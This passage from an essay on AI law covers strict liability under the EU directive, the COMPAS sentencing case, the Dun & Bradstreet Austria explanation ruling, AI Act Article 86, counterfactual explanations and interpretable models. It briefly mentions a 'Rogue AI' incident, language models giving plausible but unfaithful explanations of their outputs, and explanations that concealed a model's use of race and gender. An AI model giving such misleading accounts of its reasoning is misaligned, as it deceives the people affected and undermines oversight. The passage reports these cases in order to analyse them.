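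The main reply to the critics is that injuries cost money under any rule. If Ruth's developer took every reasonable precaution, a fault rule leaves her to pay for her broken hip herself. The developer can buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers. The European Union calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. It also expects clear rules to encourage people and businesses to adopt AI.

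Opacity strengthens this reply. Under a fault rule, a judge has to decide what reasonable care means for a technology whose own makers disagree about how to test it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its defects cause, and so has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. Hawley expects liability to have this effect, and told a Senate hearing that companies might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the White House and much of the industry prefer voluntary commitments. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop feeling "morally bound".

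Both sides are mostly making predictions. The Commission has to report on the directive's costs and benefits, including whether companies can get insurance, by December 2030. Until then, nobody will have much evidence of how strict liability affects AI developers in Europe.

Small developers have the strongest complaint, because one serious injury could bankrupt a firm of five people and the directive doesn't let countries cap the compensation. It does exempt free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. It also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small software firm. If such a firm had supplied the dosing software for Ruth's app, the app's maker could have agreed to bear the whole cost of compensating her.

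That protection depends on the larger company agreeing to it, and it doesn't stop Ruth from suing the small firm directly. A small firm that sells its own app to patients doesn't get this protection and will need insurance. An insurer can set a premium without understanding the network if it knows how often the app fails, but a new firm with few customers may not have enough records to show that.

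## What explanation is owed to a person affected by a decision

Compensation is little help to somebody who has lost almost no money. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. She had no injury like Ruth's broken hip, and perhaps nobody had been careless. She still wanted to know why she had been refused, and her attempt to find out led to years of litigation.

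An applicant who is refused a loan can use an explanation to correct mistakes in her file, judge whether the refusal was fair, and decide whether to object or apply again. A company can therefore owe her an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

The duty to explain has limits. Müller points out that people don't expect complete transparency from each other, only enough justification for the situation, and they expect much more justification from a court than from a shop. Müller also thinks the people who use a system should give the explanation, since a system would need far more moral autonomy than anyone currently attributes to AI to explain its own reasoning.

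### A secret score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report given to the judge included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in prison.

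Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and he couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis and didn't require Northpointe to reveal anything. The judges held that he had been able to challenge the scores, since he saw the same report as the sentencing judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any answers that were wrong. He could also have argued that other evidence contradicted the scores.

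The court did require every such report to include a written warning that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The warning must also state that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that it wasn't developed for sentencing. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence.

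The limits on use seem more valuable than the warning, because a judge who reads the warning learns that a score may be unreliable but not by how much. Loomis could have disputed the number of arrests, but he couldn't argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight without knowing what weight it gave them. The two sides disagreed about how it took gender into account. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who supported the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The court had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

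The sentence stood partly because the sentencing judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. That is hard to check, because people, like language models, can be wrong about what influenced them. At the sentencing, the same judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

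### A refused phone contract in Vienna

CK could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had told her only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It had also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

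An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this broke the law, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same method over about a year.

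In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't understand either. However complex its system is, the agency has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" briefly and in plain language, so that CK can see which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score the agency had sent her, the agency must explain the difference.

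The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its result. Language models often produce such explanations of their own outputs.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took almost the opposite approach to trade secrets from Wisconsin's. A company that wants to protect information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

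A customer refused a cheap phone contract has a right to learn how her score came about, while a man facing six years in prison had a right only to check the facts that went into his. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Wisconsin court, because its judges were deciding the minimum the constitution requires rather than interpreting a statute written for automated decisions. Loomis also had a hearing at which a judge gave other reasons for the sentence. But the court could have had Northpointe's method examined in confidence, and it chose not to.

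The GDPR right also has a large gap, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's judges extended the right to cover scores that another company relies on heavily. But if a manager like Herbert really weighs April's application himself, she may still have no right to an explanation under these rules.

### A newer right that may not be usable yet

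Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would give people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring and hiring, but not those for critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

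The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it. That makes sense, because April applied to Herbert's company and has never dealt with its software supplier. But the company can't pass on reasons it never received, so when it buys the system it would need to insist that the supplier provide them.

The right's start date is unclear. The Act's amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, makes August 2, 2026 the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But for everything on the Annex III list, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems until December 2, 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.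 Article 86 therefore appears to be in force, but a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. April could reply that the list already exists, and courts would have to settle the dispute.

The exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run. If a system is in use before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and new copies of the same model share the exemption. A bank that bought a scoring system in November 2027 might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 if it did not change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

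### What would have changed the answer

The suggestion that CK might learn how different data would have changed her result is close to the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell put forward in 2017. Such an explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted, for example "if your income had been €40,000, you would have got the loan". Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

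To find one, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired score. It looks for the file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the score the model gives the imaginary one, and y′ is the score needed. The first part penalises missing that score, and the second penalises changing the file. The number λ sets how much the first part counts, and the search raises it until the score is close enough. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that item typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results:

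d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose a lender requires 70 points for a loan. Its model starts at 58, adds one point for each €1,000 of income, subtracts two for each €1,000 of debt, and subtracts eight for anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from that district earns €32,000 and owes €10,000, so the score is 58 + 32 − 20 − 8 = 62, and the lender refuses the loan. Income typically varies by €8,000 and debt by €2,000.

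| What would have had to be different | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €40,000 | 70 | 8/8 = 1.0 |
| Debt of €6,000 | 70 | 4/2 = 2.0 |
| Income of €36,000 and debt of €8,000 | 70 | 4/8 + 2/2 = 1.5 |
| A home in another district | 70 | Depends on how the lender compares districts |

With λ at 1, leaving the file unchanged gives a penalty of (62 − 70)² = 64, while raising the income to €40,000 gives a penalty of only 1.0. λ has to be large because at 0.01, leaving the file unchanged would give a penalty of just 0.64, and the search would return an imaginary applicant who still didn't get the loan.

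All four statements in the table are true. Leaving the district aside, the formula would pick the one about income, because its distance is smallest. But if debts typically varied by €8,000 too, the change in debt would have a distance of only 0.5, and the applicant would hear about debt instead, even though nothing about the model or the applicant had changed. The formula also doesn't account for how the applicant might find it far easier to pay off €4,000 than to get a raise of €8,000.

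The statement about the district could start a discrimination complaint. A lender that wanted to avoid one could truthfully send the statement about income instead. Wachter and colleagues favoured giving people several counterfactuals, which helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones.

Even with all four statements, the applicant couldn't tell how the model works. A second lender could use no points at all and accept anybody who earns at least €40,000, owes at most €6,000, lives outside the district, or earns at least €36,000 and owes at most €8,000. This applicant would get the same four statements from both lenders. But a neighbour who earned €20,000 and owed €6,000 would get a loan from the second lender, while the first would give them a score of 58 and refuse.

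Wachter and colleagues see this as an advantage because companies can explain individual decisions without revealing their models. Such an explanation helps an applicant who only wants to know how to qualify, provided the lender doesn't change the model in the meantime. It is less useful for contesting a decision, because knowing that €40,000 would have been enough doesn't show whether requiring it was fair.

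### Using a model that people can read

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly. An explanation from a separate, simpler model can't match the original in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

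Rudin also argues that getting a readable model doesn't usually require giving up accuracy. When the data consists of meaningful items such as ages, incomes and arrest counts, and has been prepared carefully, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. COMPAS is one of Rudin's main examples. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. One of the rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences.

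Other research suggests the same. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Walmsley mentions later work that found COMPAS was not significantly better than untrained people.

Loomis had 12 earlier arrests, so he would probably have done no better under Rudin's rules. But he could have argued that an arrest isn't a conviction, or that a cut-off of three is arbitrary, and the judge could have understood him.

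Critics of this proposal have a stronger case when the data are images or text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so there is no short list of facts to build rules from, and no readable model handles language nearly as well as current language models. Rudin replies that researchers can build image models that show which examples they compare a picture with. A doctor can then see which parts of a mammogram the model matched, but may still not know why it rated them as similar. If an opaque system finds cancers that a readable one misses, patients have good reason to prefer the opaque one.

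This objection has little force for sentencing, hiring and lending, where the data are mostly the kind Rudin has in mind. Accuracy is also harder to judge there. A hospital eventually learns whether a tumour was malignant, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how well a readable one performs on the same task, which would test the point case by case. A company would find it hard to object to this except on grounds of cost.

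A second objection is that people don't always make good use of a model they can read. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. A readable model may be more useful to a lawyer or an auditor with time to study it than to a busy clerk.

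A model can also be clear and still unfair. The lender's model in the example is about as readable as a model can be, and it takes eight points off people's scores because of where they live. Unlike with an opaque model, anyone who saw this one would know about the deduction.

### Whether explanations help people object

Explanations may mostly reassure people. Longer explanations made users trust chatbots' answers more without helping them spot mistakes. In a 2020 study, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed law students explanations of a bail-decision model that used race and gender. Some of the explanations matched the model's predictions closely but left out race and gender, and students who saw these were much more willing to trust the model.

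SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes three papers from 2026 that go further in their criticism. A systematic review found that research meant to connect the law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. A legal scholar in Poland called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany concluded that mathematical limits prevent the most popular explanation methods from showing whether a decision was wrong.

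The German group's conclusion seems plausible in the loan example, because all four counterfactuals would be true whether or not the penalty for the district was lawful. But as the article describes them, these papers are about what explanations can contain. A direct test would give an explanation to some of the people who had been refused, then count how many in each group objected and how many mistaken decisions were reversed. Without such results, it is too early to say that explanations don't help.

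The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. In the experiments on blame, only discriminatory reasons made people blame the developer and the company more. Companies have little incentive to send applicants such reasons, so someone independent has to be able to look for them.

When nobody can explain how a system works, Walmsley suggests ensuring that people can at least challenge its results. That requires a reviewer with the authority to change the decision and enough time to reconsider it. The GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, but a reviewer who can't see the system's reasons is in the same position as Herbert. Records of other decisions would help reviewers find patterns that are hard to see in a single case. For example, a recruitment tool Amazon built marked down CVs containing words associated with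 women, which is hard to detect from one CV.

The challenge also has to be quick. CK won her case in October 2019, and in February 2025 she was still trying to get the ruling enforced. Few people would go to that much trouble over a phone contract, and someone who needs a loan or a job can't wait that long.
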